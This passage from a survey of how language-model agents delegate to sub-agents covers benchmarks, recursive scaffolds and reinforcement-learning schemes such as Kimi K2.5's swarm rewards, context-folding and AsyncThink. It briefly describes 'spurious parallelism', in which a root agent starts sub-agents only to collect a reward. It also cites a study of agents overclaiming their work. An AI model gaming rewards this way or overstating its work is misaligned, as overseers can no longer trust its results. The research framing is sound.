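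The group used roughly 100,000 tokens per bug and the separate agents used 310,000, but this overstates the group's advantage because about half of its bugs were in places where the separate agents had no instructions to look. In the directories that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per bug. The two searches had only 12 bugs in common, so coordination mainly changed where the agents looked.

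A single agent has the advantage when the answer depends on combining all the information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents each held different pieces of the information needed to make a choice. Most groups had trouble pooling what they knew. According to 冷眸, even the best picked the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent could with all the information.

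Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Worse Together*, where simulated users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Those agents represented different people, which makes the problem harder than dividing one user's task, but a sub-agent that sees only its own part can have the same trouble accounting for the rest of the job.

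### A simulation of tasks with many dependencies

Most large projects fall somewhere between a list of independent parts and a single chain of steps. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates these intermediate cases without using a language model. In the simulation, a task is a network of steps, and an agent can start a step only when every step it depends on is complete. Whenever one agent runs out of available steps, a coordinator starts another agent on any step that is ready.

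Chai generated these networks to resemble two real ones from automated searches for better ways to train a language model and an image generator. A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Every step after the first is a variant of one in the layer above, and some also combine several earlier steps. The time per step rises evenly from one unit in the top layer to ten in the deepest.

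Those settings limit how much a swarm can speed up the task. Ignoring random variation, all the steps together take roughly 3,000 units of work. A path from the top layer to the bottom takes 93.5 units, however many agents there are. Even an unlimited number of agents could therefore finish only about 30 times as fast as one agent.

Chai measures success in two ways, and extra agents have different work to do under each. Coverage is the share of steps completed, which would suit a search for bugs. The best score is the highest value of any completed step, which suits a search for one good training recipe. A step's value is that of its best predecessor plus a random change. The share of variants that are improvements falls from about five in six near the top to about one in three in the deepest layer.

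In the real language-model network, the best recipe was 94% of the way down. Reaching that depth in a typical simulated task takes about 84 units of time, even for an agent that makes no wrong turns. More agents can try more branches, so one of them is more likely to be on the right path, but they cannot shorten it. Chai fitted the simulation to only two real networks, so the proportions could be quite different for, say, legal research or building a database.

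### Will better models make division unnecessary?

A model with a larger context window can take on more of a task at once, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. If context windows and models keep improving, most tasks might eventually be simpler and cheaper to do in one run.

There is good evidence that a stronger model can reduce the need to divide a task. In 2025, Anthropic reported that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. The study that 虎嗅网 describes found that a team was much less likely to help once the single agent scored above about 45%, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement and a team still has the overhead of coordination.

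By October 2026, Anthropic was advising some of its customers to remove sub-agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often did better than a set of specialised sub-agents. The single agent was also often cheaper and faster, and one customer measured about twice the speed, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). The sub-agents did worse partly because details got lost each time one agent summarised its work for another.

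Many of those companies had given each department its own sub-agent, so the divisions followed the organisation chart instead of the structure of the task. The results are evidence against that practice more than against splitting up a long list. Even so, delegation can be wasteful in ordinary searches. In *Claude Codeに「サブエージェントを使って」と書くのはやめよう*, the developer yunany90 measured 288 runs of Claude Code and found that telling it to use sub-agents raised the cost by as much as 221% without finding more material.

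The main argument for dividing a task that fits in the window is that it can reduce the total number of tokens the model processes. An agent working in a loop normally sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. If it reads 50 files of 10,000 tokens each, one per turn, the model processes 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 20,000 on the second and 500,000 on the last, for a total of 12.75 million. Fifty sub-agents that read one file each would process about 500,000 tokens in total, plus their instructions.

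A test by Doubleword, a company that sells access to models, shows how large this effect can be. In *The swarm that designs itself*, a single agent with a million-token window used 27.7 million tokens to complete about 7% of a code audit, while a swarm completed the whole audit with 5.6 million. According to Doubleword's documentation, about 95% of the single agent's tokens were repeats of its own history. Doubleword puts the costs at about $1,800 for the single agent and $6.70 for the swarm, but the $1,800 is a projection and the two systems used different models. The token counts are better evidence than the prices, though they also come from a company with a product to sell.

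Models also don't always use everything in a larger window well, as GPT-5's falling scores on long lists showed. Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a long context measurably harms a single agent's performance, when a task has parallel parts that need fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

A better model does not remove the advantage of working in parallel. Virani (2026) recounts in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that they returned an answer after 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that was about a hundred years of agent time. A single agent might have duplicated less work, but it would have had to be hundreds or thousands of times more efficient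 to finish in the same week.

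## Where do untrained models go wrong when they delegate?

Even when a task is suitable for splitting up, a fixed model may split it badly. In the failed runs that researchers have examined, models started hundreds of unnecessary sub-agents, wrote code that crashed, trusted wrong answers from sub-agents and discarded correct ones. Better instructions fix some of these faults, and the more they can fix, the less reason there is to train a model to delegate.

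### Too many sub-agents, or none

Models differ widely in how readily they delegate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents long review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, with prompts that neither asked for sub-agents nor ruled them out. GLM-5.3 delegated in 74 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61 and Claude Fable in 44. Claude Opus 5 and the Codex and Gemini CLI agents never delegated. The material for each job fitted in every model's context window, so no agent had to delegate. Sonnet and Fable generally read more of the material when they delegated, but they chose when to do so, so differences between the jobs may explain this.

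Qwen3-Coder delegates far too much. With the prompt Zhang and colleagues had written for GPT-5, it made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. They added a warning that calls were expensive and that each should cover about 200,000 characters, but its correct runs on OOLONG still averaged about 500 sub-calls. In one run, it had to find which of two kinds of question was more common in a list of 3,182, and it wrote a function that classified one question per call. GPT-5 makes roughly ten calls for a task like this.

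### More layers of recursion

At depth 1, only the root agent writes code. For greater depths, Zhang and colleagues add a second function that gives a sub-agent its own Python session and lets it start further sub-agents. The root agent chooses between the two functions for each call, so the depths in this table are maximums.

| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
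|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained mainly on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose by 18 points and its average cost rose by only six cents. That test has just 20 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell to 26.0 at depth 2, ten points below its score with no scaffold.

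Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, meaning code that Python cannot parse. Qwen3-Coder's runs contained far more of them than GPT-5's, even when the final answer was correct. Sub-agents that write code make the same errors and return their failed outputs to the agents that called them. Suppose each agent that writes code has a 5% chance of failing this way. If only the root agent writes code, 95% of runs avoid this failure, but if 20 sub-agents write code too, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

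This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues counted the errors only in depth-1 runs, so they only inferred that the errors spread through sub-agents. Syntax errors also don't explain why Qwen3-Coder gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The type of task may matter, because a count is wrong if any batch is missing, while a search can succeed if one sub-agent finds the right document. Averaged over the four tests, Qwen3-Coder's score falls only slightly, from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3.

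### A reproduction with two other models

Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026) is much more pessimistic about depth. Wang tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on OOLONG and on S-NIAH, a simple test in which a model must find one fact, such as a "magic number", in a long irrelevant text.

| | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
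| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The runs also became much slower. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question without the scaffold, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang attributes the extra time at depth 2 to sub-calls that ran one after another and often rechecked answers the model already had. The model was not writing more text, since its token use fell slightly between depths 1 and 2.

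Wang found three types of failure in the logs. In the first, the model answered from memory instead of from the text. Asked for the magic numbers in a document, DeepSeek listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. In the second, the model confused its Python session with its reply to the user. Kimi worked on one question for 20 minutes and then returned a line of code that would have printed the answer. In the third, the model checked and explained too much. DeepSeek spent 12 minutes on a question that called for a one-line comparison and returned a long step-by-step essay.

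These examples are more informative than the scores. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so each question is worth five points. Kimi's drop on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 2 is one question, and DeepSeek's is less than two. Only DeepSeek's drop from 100 to 70 on S-NIAH, a difference of six questions, is hard to explain by chance. The OOLONG lists were also short, from about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, and GPT-5 consistently benefited from the scaffold only beyond about 16,000 tokens.

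DeepSeek scored zero without the scaffold because, according to Wang's appendix, it found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The jump from 0 to 42.1 with the scaffold may therefore be mostly a gain in formatting, and these runs don't show whether the scaffold helped DeepSeek count. All of Kimi's scaffold runs failed at first because the scaffold could not read replies that included the model's reasoning, and Wang had to write a fix.

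### Answers lost on the way back

Untrained models often have trouble ending a run correctly. In the implementation that Zhang and colleagues used, a model ends a run either by typing its answer in a marked form or by naming the variable that holds it. In the Qwen3-Coder runs they collected as training data, the model misused the first option in 16% of turns and the second in 13%. Other models sometimes submitted a plan as the final answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which reasons at length before it replies, sometimes reached its output limit before finishing its answer.

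This can be expensive. The OOLONG-Pairs run in which Qwen3-Coder ignored its own list of 8,515 pairs cost $1.12. The model tried to return the list, but the attempt did not register. It then checked the pairs, printed statistics about them and restarted the whole classification with new sub-agents. It repeated this about five times before typing out a wrong answer.

Newer models still have trouble with a related step, combining what the sub-agents send back. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as root agents on eight kinds of task, from downloading files to writing survey articles. The root agent could not use tools or do the work itself, so its score depended on how well it delegated. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. Another model then graded how well each root agent had split the task, assigned the parts and combined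 the results. Combining received the lowest grades, especially among the weaker models. The grades are a model's opinion, but they fit the pattern in the logs that starting sub-agents is easier than making good use of their answers.

### A strong model that tried to do everything itself

The LongCoT-mini benchmark shows how badly even a strong model can judge what to delegate. Each of its 500 problems is made up of smaller ones that depend on each other's answers, and models can generally solve the smaller ones separately. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with and without written hints on how to divide the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

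| | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Scaffold, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Scaffold, depth 1, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the scaffold raised the model's overall score but cut its mathematics score to almost zero. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, read the records and found that in most cases the root agent had tried to solve a sub-problem by brute force, with code that went through possible answers until it ran out of time and crashed the session. Sometimes the agent delegated the sub-problems, but it rarely checked the answers. This is risky when each answer feeds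 into the next. If ten linked sub-problems each have a 95% chance of being solved correctly, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%.

The overall rise from 38.7 to 50.6 is also weak evidence for delegation. The benchmark's creators had already pointed out that a code environment inflates scores in logic and chess, where a model can write a program that solves the puzzle. In the other three subjects, the average fell from 34.5 to 22.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same weakness as GPT-5.2 when the developer Raymond Weitekamp ran it in another version of the scaffold. Its overall score rose from 13.0 to 45.4, but it solved only 6.3% of the mathematics problems and 4.0% of the computer science problems.

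Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code read the runs overnight and write tips for avoiding the mistakes. Under these tips, the root agent should do no mathematics itself. It should first have a sub-agent list the smaller problems and note which ones depend on which. It should then delegate every problem whose inputs it already has, check the answers, for example with a second sub-agent, and copy the verified values into the next round of instructions. With these tips, the score in mathematics rose from 5.6 to 32.0 and the overall score from 50.6 to 65.6.

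The scaffold and the hints worked much better together than separately. A similar set of hints lowered the score of GPT-5.2 without the scaffold, and Zhang and Khattab suggest that a model has trouble carrying out the plan in the hints in one long chain of reasoning. In mathematics, however, the model scored 37.0 with only the hints, five points more than with both, so the hints may have mattered more there than the sub-agents.

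A more serious problem is that the hints came from failed runs on the same benchmark that later tested them, and they describe how its problems are built. GPT-5.2 scored 65.6 when it knew the structure of the problems, so the score is not evidence that it would find a good plan for an unfamiliar kind of problem. Testing that would require problems that Claude Code had not seen.

Still, the result weakens the benchmark creators' view that models need training for such problems, since nobody changed GPT-5.2's weights. Another model wrote the plan. The result fits Zhang and Khattab's "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis, that models can do more than the ways people use them reveal.

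### Taking the control code away from the model

If the code a model writes is the problem, a developer can stop the model from writing code. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces that code with a small library of tested operations, such as splitting a text, applying the same step to every part and combining the results. A planning program decides how to split the input, and the model reads only the smallest pieces. When an input of n tokens is split into k parts at each layer until the pieces hold at most τ tokens, the number of layers is log_k(n/τ), rounded up. For example, a list of four million tokens, split into ten parts at each layer until the pieces hold at most 20,000 tokens, needs three layers. The run always ends, and the developer can work out the maximum cost in advance.

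This system, called λ-RLM, beat the ordinary recursive scaffold in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four kinds of task. It was also three to four times as fast. The average gain was as high as 21.9 points for weak models, which suggests that they had lost many of their points by controlling the work badly rather than by misreading the text. But λ-RLM is less flexible, because people chose the operations and the plan for each kind of task. It is close to a hand-written workflow and would be little help with a task that doesn't fit one of its plans.

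*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) still lets the model write code, but has it explore several candidate programs and choose between them using signs of its own uncertainty. This matched or beat the recursive scaffold without sub-agents, and the paper concludes that recursion is not the main source of the scaffold's gains. That conclusion is too broad for newer models, since sub-agents added more than code did to Qwen3.8-27B's average score. But the result supports the idea that choosing a good program is a large part of the difficulty.

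### How much examples can teach

Zhang and colleagues varied the worked examples in the recursive scaffold's prompt for GPT-5 on OOLONG and classified the model's first attempt to divide each task. Examples greatly improved both the first attempt and the final score, even when they came from an unrelated task. GPT-5 often recovered from a poor first attempt, but it did better overall when it started well.

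Lessons from earlier runs can help too, though usually less. Gao and colleagues summarised past runs as workflows, practical tips and notes on what each sub-agent's model did well, and added these lessons to the root agent's prompt. GPT-5.4 gained about 6.4 points on both diagnosing software failures and writing long articles, 2.9 on web searches, and only 0.25 on questions about large sets of documents. The same lessons helped four other models in 14 of 16 comparisons. Like the hints for LongCoT-mini, the lessons came from runs on the benchmark itself, so gains on new tasks might be smaller.

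*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (May 2026) introduced DOLORES, an agent that is the most thorough attempt to replace training with examples. It resembles the recursive scaffold but is designed to take much smaller steps, each of which is ordinary code, a model call or a call to another DOLORES agent. For each benchmark, the researchers made up two or three similar tasks, talked through how they would solve them and turned their reasoning into five to ten short examples.

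One test question asked what percentage of the dice rolls in a set of Dungeons & Dragons transcripts were fours. With Qwen3-32B, the ordinary recursive scaffold searched the text for the digit 4 and answered 8%. DOLORES split the transcripts into eight episodes, had a sub-agent count the rolls in each and added up the counts. It found 26 fours in 1,188 rolls and correctly answered 2%.

DOLORES beat all four competing scaffolds in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison somewhat favored DOLORES, because on at least two of the benchmarks the ordinary recursive scaffold's examples showed how to use the tools, not how to divide the tasks. Removing DOLORES's examples was a better test. Without them, Qwen3-32B's scores fell by an average of 70%, to below those of the ordinary recursive scaffold on all four benchmarks. Replacing the examples with a description of the principles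 behind them led to even lower scores than removing them.

So Qwen3-32B could imitate a good division of a task but could not work one out from general advice. GPT-5.2 did benefit from hints that were mostly written instructions. This could be because it is a much stronger model, or because its hints were specific to the problems and included code.

DOLORES also casts doubt on Wang's conclusion that deeper recursion breaks current models. Its runs used models of only 8 to 70 billion parameters, yet reached an average maximum depth of 2.9, and fewer than 0.1% went deeper than ten layers. Good examples may matter more than a limit on depth, although the researchers did not test the same agent at different depths.

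With all this delegation, DOLORES used an average of 12.9 times as many tokens as the other scaffolds. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, the researchers ran the best competing scaffold three to ten times per question, enough to match DOLORES's token use, and took the most common answer. This changed the competing scaffold's scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES still scored higher on every benchmark.

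The researchers acknowledge that DOLORES cannot handle a new field whose tasks must be divided very differently from those in its existing examples until someone writes examples for that field. That person has to understand the scaffold and the model's abilities as well as the subject, which few doctors or lawyers do. A field such as medicine might also need so many examples that they would overload the model reading them.

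## How is a model trained to use one layer of helpers?

Training can teach a model to divide tasks, which stores the skill in its weights instead of in hand-written examples. The methods below keep the scaffold, and most use a root agent with one layer of sub-agents. They differ mainly in which agents they train.

### Copying a larger model's runs

Qwen3-8B is a small open model that did badly in the recursive scaffold, partly because it is weak at writing code. Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate Qwen3-Coder, which has 60 times as many parameters, and called the result RLM-Qwen3-8B.

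To collect the records, they ran Qwen3-Coder as the root agent on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of long documents, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. This produced 2,250 runs. They discarded every run that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. They then split each run into training examples, one for each turn of the root agent. The input is the root agent's history up to that point, and the output to imitate is what Qwen3-Coder wrote next. They also dropped turns with more than about 100,000 characters of history, which would not have fit in the smaller model's context window.

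The model is not trained to imitate the sub-agents' replies. In the counting example, it would practise writing the loop that sends out batches of 500 questions, but not counting the questions in a batch. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough because a sub-agent at depth 1 receives an ordinary request, which Qwen3-8B can already answer. The unfamiliar parts are working on a prompt stored in a variable and judging when a sub-call is useful. Leaving out the sub-calls also greatly reduces the computing needed for training, since they can contain far more text than the root agent's own turns. The whole training run took 48 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

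On benchmarks unrelated to its training tasks, the trained model scored a median of 28.3% higher than the original Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold, and its runs were more than three times as fast. So training the root agent alone can help. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version with better sub-agents, so their experiment doesn't show how much that would have added. If Qwen3-8B sub-agents often miscount a batch, a better root agent can only send them smaller batches or check their answers.

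The smaller model also learns the larger model's mistakes by imitation. Qwen3-Coder made errors in ending its runs, which hurt the smaller model's performance until Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to correct them in the records. Other mistakes probably remained, because any run that scored above zero could stay in the training data. Zhang and colleagues expect that such models will need larger-scale training, ideally on their own attempts, to perform at their best.

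### Credit for a team's result

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, but it has to work out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward. A common method, called GRPO, runs the model several times on the same task and compares the results. A run with reward R gets an "advantage" of

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of eight runs succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. Training then makes every token the model wrote in a successful run more likely, and every token in a failed run less likely.

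When many agents in a run share one reward, it can be a poor measure of what each agent did. Suppose 39 of 40 sub-agents count their batches correctly and one makes a large mistake. The total is wrong, so training makes the 39 correct counts less likely too. In another run, two sub-agents' errors might cancel out, and both would be rewarded.

These misjudgements average out over enough runs, because good counting leads to success more often than bad counting. But the more sub-agents there are, the more runs are needed. If 40 sub-agents succeed or fail independently, and the reward is the share that succeed, each one's result accounts for only a fortieth of the variance in the reward.

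One remedy is to grade agents individually. PettingLLMs, a framework for training groups of language models, combines a reward for the team's success with rewards for each agent. This works only where someone can score each agent's work separately. A programmer can write a test for one function, but scoring one sub-agent's background reading for a report is much harder.

### Training only the root agent

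Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, avoided the problem by not training the sub-agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a model whose root agent can start sub-agents that work in parallel. Kimi's launch announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

During this training, the sub-agents run on a frozen checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at an earlier stage of training, and reinforcement learning changes only the root agent. Training treats a sub-agent's report as outside information, like a web page. A bad report therefore doesn't change how sub-agents behave, but the root agent can learn to give clearer instructions or check the answer. To save computation, Moonshot started with small models as sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

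The reward for a run has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The other two deal with ways in which a root agent can fail to learn to delegate:

- The term r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents. Without it, the root agent may settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call "serial collapse". An agent that delegates badly at first earns less than one that works alone, so it may stop delegating before it gets any better.
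- The term r_finish rewards sub-tasks that sub-agents complete. It counteracts "spurious parallelism", in which the root agent starts many sub-agents just to collect r_parallel, without dividing the task sensibly.

Over the course of training, Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. By the end, the reward depended only on the result, so the root agent had no reason to delegate unless doing so improved it.

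Moonshot also limited each run by its "critical steps", a measure of elapsed time. The Kimi Team divide a run into stages. Each stage counts the root agent's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Suppose the root agent takes one step to start four sub-agents, and they need 10, 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents took 71 steps in total. Starting more sub-agents on other work would not lower the 41, but splitting the longest job into four equal parts would lower it to 11. The measure therefore favours balanced divisions. But it doesn't include total work, so it suits users who care more about speed than cost.

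The training tasks included broad searches, searches with several lines of reasoning, large batches of downloads, and analysis of long documents. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but a single agent would have had trouble finishing the tasks within the limits.

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 on BrowseComp with the swarm and 60.6 alone. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On Moonshot's own swarm benchmark, with tasks designed to favour parallel work, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3.

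Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from keeping the context short. A single agent scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm, when the scaffold discarded its old history.

These results also don't isolate the effect of the training. The Kimi Team compare a swarm with a single agent, both using the trained model, and give no scores for a swarm with an untrained root agent. During training, the success rate and the amount of parallel work rose together, which suggests that the model was learning to delegate better, but it may also have been improving in other ways. The scores also don't show how well Moonshot's latest models perform. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) cites a later report on Kimi K3.

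### Training the branches too

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the main task and the sub-tasks at once. The model has two special actions besides its ordinary tools. It uses `branch` to start a sub-task, writing a description and instructions for it, and `return` to end the sub-task with a message about the outcome. The scaffold then removes everything between the two actions from the context and keeps only the message. In one run with four branches, this reduced 107,000 tokens of work to 6,000.

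Unlike the usual sub-agent, a branch starts with the main thread's context instead of an empty one, so it depends less on good instructions. Branches run one at a time, and a branch can't start another branch.

Sun and colleagues found that rewarding only success or failure did not teach the model to manage its context. It did too much work in the main thread, which filled the window, or it finished a sub-task and carried on with the rest of the job in the same branch. So they added penalties for particular parts of a run:

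- When the main thread takes up more than half of the window, every token in it gets −1, except in turns that start a branch.
- When a branch strays from its assigned sub-task, in the judgement of the small model GPT-5-nano, every token in the branch gets −0.2.
- When a tool call fails, every token in that turn gets −1.

They add the penalty Q to the run's reward R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and limit the sum to between 0 and 1 before calculating the advantage. If four of eight runs succeed, an ordinary token in a successful run has an advantage of +1. A token in a branch that strayed has +0.6, and a token in an overlong main thread has −1, as if the run had failed. In a failed run the sum is already at its minimum, so the penalties make no difference and every token has −1, even where the work was good.

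Sun and colleagues trained ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on 680 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 740 software problems, then tested it on 150 other BrowseComp-Plus questions and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The branching agent had a window of about 33,000 tokens and could use up to ten branches, while the single agent had a window ten times as large. The table gives the percentage solved before and after reinforcement learning.

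| | BrowseComp-Plus, before | BrowseComp-Plus, after | SWE-Bench, before | SWE-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, large window | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Compaction | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Branching, trained without penalties | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Branching, trained with penalties | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

This is close to the full four-way comparison, and it is good evidence that training matters. Before training, the model did better as a single agent than with branches on both tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, training without penalties added 14.7 points to the branching agent's score, and the penalties added another 5.3. Training without penalties added only 6.2 points to the single agent's score. On SWE-Bench, the trained branching agent finished just 0.6 points, or three problems, ahead of the single agent, though it used a much smaller context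 window.

Without the penalties, training raised the scores but reduced the share of SWE-Bench runs that finished within the context limit from 78% to 61%. With them, the share rose to 96%, and the average main thread shrank from about 47,000 tokens to 9,000. Training also increased the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus from 12.9 to 19.2, so some of the agent's gain there probably came from searching longer.

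This kind of training can be unstable because a model's summaries become part of its later input, so a change in how it summarises affects all its other decisions. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that treating a summary like any other action overlooks this effect. They calculate the training signal for summaries separately, and report that training is more stable and about five times as fast.

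### Learning to fork and join

Branches in Context-Folding take turns. In AsyncThink, which Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, developed at Microsoft Research, sub-agents work while the root agent carries on thinking. The root agent, which they call the organizer, can take four actions:

- Think: continue its own reasoning.
- Fork: give a question to a free worker.
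- Join: ask for a worker's answer, and wait if it isn't ready.
- Answer: end the run.

Workers are copies of the same model. They receive a system prompt and the question, but not the organizer's reasoning. The agents have no web search or other outside tools, so they can only reason about a problem in text.

Training began with Qwen3-4B imitating examples that GPT-4o wrote of an organizer and its workers. GPT-4o nearly always used the same two patterns of forks and joins, so Chi and colleagues generated random patterns and told it which one to follow. The examples taught Qwen3-4B how to write the actions, though not how to get correct answers with them.

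Reinforcement learning came next. A run with a formatting error, such as joining a worker that didn't exist, received a fixed penalty. Any other run received

R = R_A + λ · R_η,

where R_A measures the accuracy of the answer and R_η rewards keeping several agents busy at once. The concurrency reward stops rising above a set threshold, because it is easier to keep workers busy than to solve the problem. Chi and colleagues then gave the same advantage to every token that the organizer and the workers wrote. They made no attempt to find out which worker had helped.

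This simple method worked well on multi-solution countdown, a number puzzle that involves finding four different ways to combine given numbers to reach a target. AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of puzzles. The same model scored about 70% when Chi and colleagues trained it to reason in a single chain, and voting between two such chains hardly helped. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, AsyncThink scored 73.3 and a vote among four chains scored 72.8, so the main benefit there was a 28% shorter wait.

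Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 0.0 to 89.0 on the puzzles and from 3.6 to 73.3 on AMC-23. These gains are little evidence about delegation, because the starting model had learned only the format from GPT-4o's examples. Chi and colleagues don't report how the original Qwen3-4B did in the scaffold. Much of the rise must have come from learning to solve the problems at all, since a single chain also reached about 70% on the puzzles after training.

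In other tests, Chi and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what the model needed in order to learn to delegate. Without the initial examples, it used the fork action but never learned to have agents work at the same time, and it scored only 64.8 on the puzzles. Without the concurrency reward, it scored 85.3 and the wait was 38% longer. They also tried an extra reward for starting new workers after a join, but this sometimes led the model into a fixed routine of nearly sequential work. Moonshot ran into a similar problem, so the tendency to fall back on working alone doesn't seem limited to one model or scaffold.

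### Four agents with one reward

A small experiment from November 2026 shows that a shared reward can be enough to train agents that all have the same job. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, published a recipe in which four agents share the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), each agent receives only a number from 1 to 99 and its teammates' names. The agents exchange messages until one submits all four numbers in order. The team gets one reward, minus a penalty for the tokens it generates.

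oaoage's *TRL* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 6.6% over the first five training updates to 82.3% over the last five of 75. The number of tokens per attempt fell by 37%, to about 8,000. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems that it had not seen in training. An untrained team that made eight attempts and kept the best succeeded on only 37.5% of problems, and it used about 103,000 tokens on each. Extra attempts were therefore a poor substitute for training here.

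Credit is easier to assign in this task than in most because the four agents share their weights and do the same work. Anything one agent learns about sending a clear message helps all four, so it hardly matters whose message improved the result. It would matter more in a team with a root agent and specialised sub-agents.

The experiment doesn't involve delegation, because no agent divides the task or gives instructions. It also doesn't show that a team is better than one agent. A single agent with all four numbers would only have to sort them, and the team members need to communicate only because the task hides the numbers from them. 智东西 says a later post in the series will compare a team with a single agent on the same budget, using tasks that one agent can do alone.

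### Hints that disappear after training

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning when every attempt at a task fails, because all the rewards are equal. This is a serious obstacle for delegation, since an untrained model may almost never divide a hard task well. One proposal is to put hints in the prompt early in training, so that some attempts succeed, and remove the hints later. The delegation scaffold could stay in place.

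Zhang and colleagues, a University of Minnesota and JPMorgan group separate from the developers of recursive language models, explain in *AutoScaffold* why hints can help. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the group includes both successes and failures is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

GPT-5.2's success rate on LongCoT-mini mathematics is 5.6% without hints and 32.0% with them. At those rates, eight attempts at a problem would include both successes and failures 37% of the time without hints and 95% of the time with them. Hints can also be too strong. If every attempt succeeds, the rewards are all equal, just as they are when every attempt fails, and the model may have learned only to follow the hint.

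In AutoScaffold, a teacher model with frozen weights regularly examines a student model's attempts and works out why they fail. It writes general strategies for each kind of task and specific hints for problems the student can't yet solve. Before adopting a new strategy, the teacher compares how the student performs using the new strategy, the old one and no strategy. It changes or withdraws its help as the student improves.

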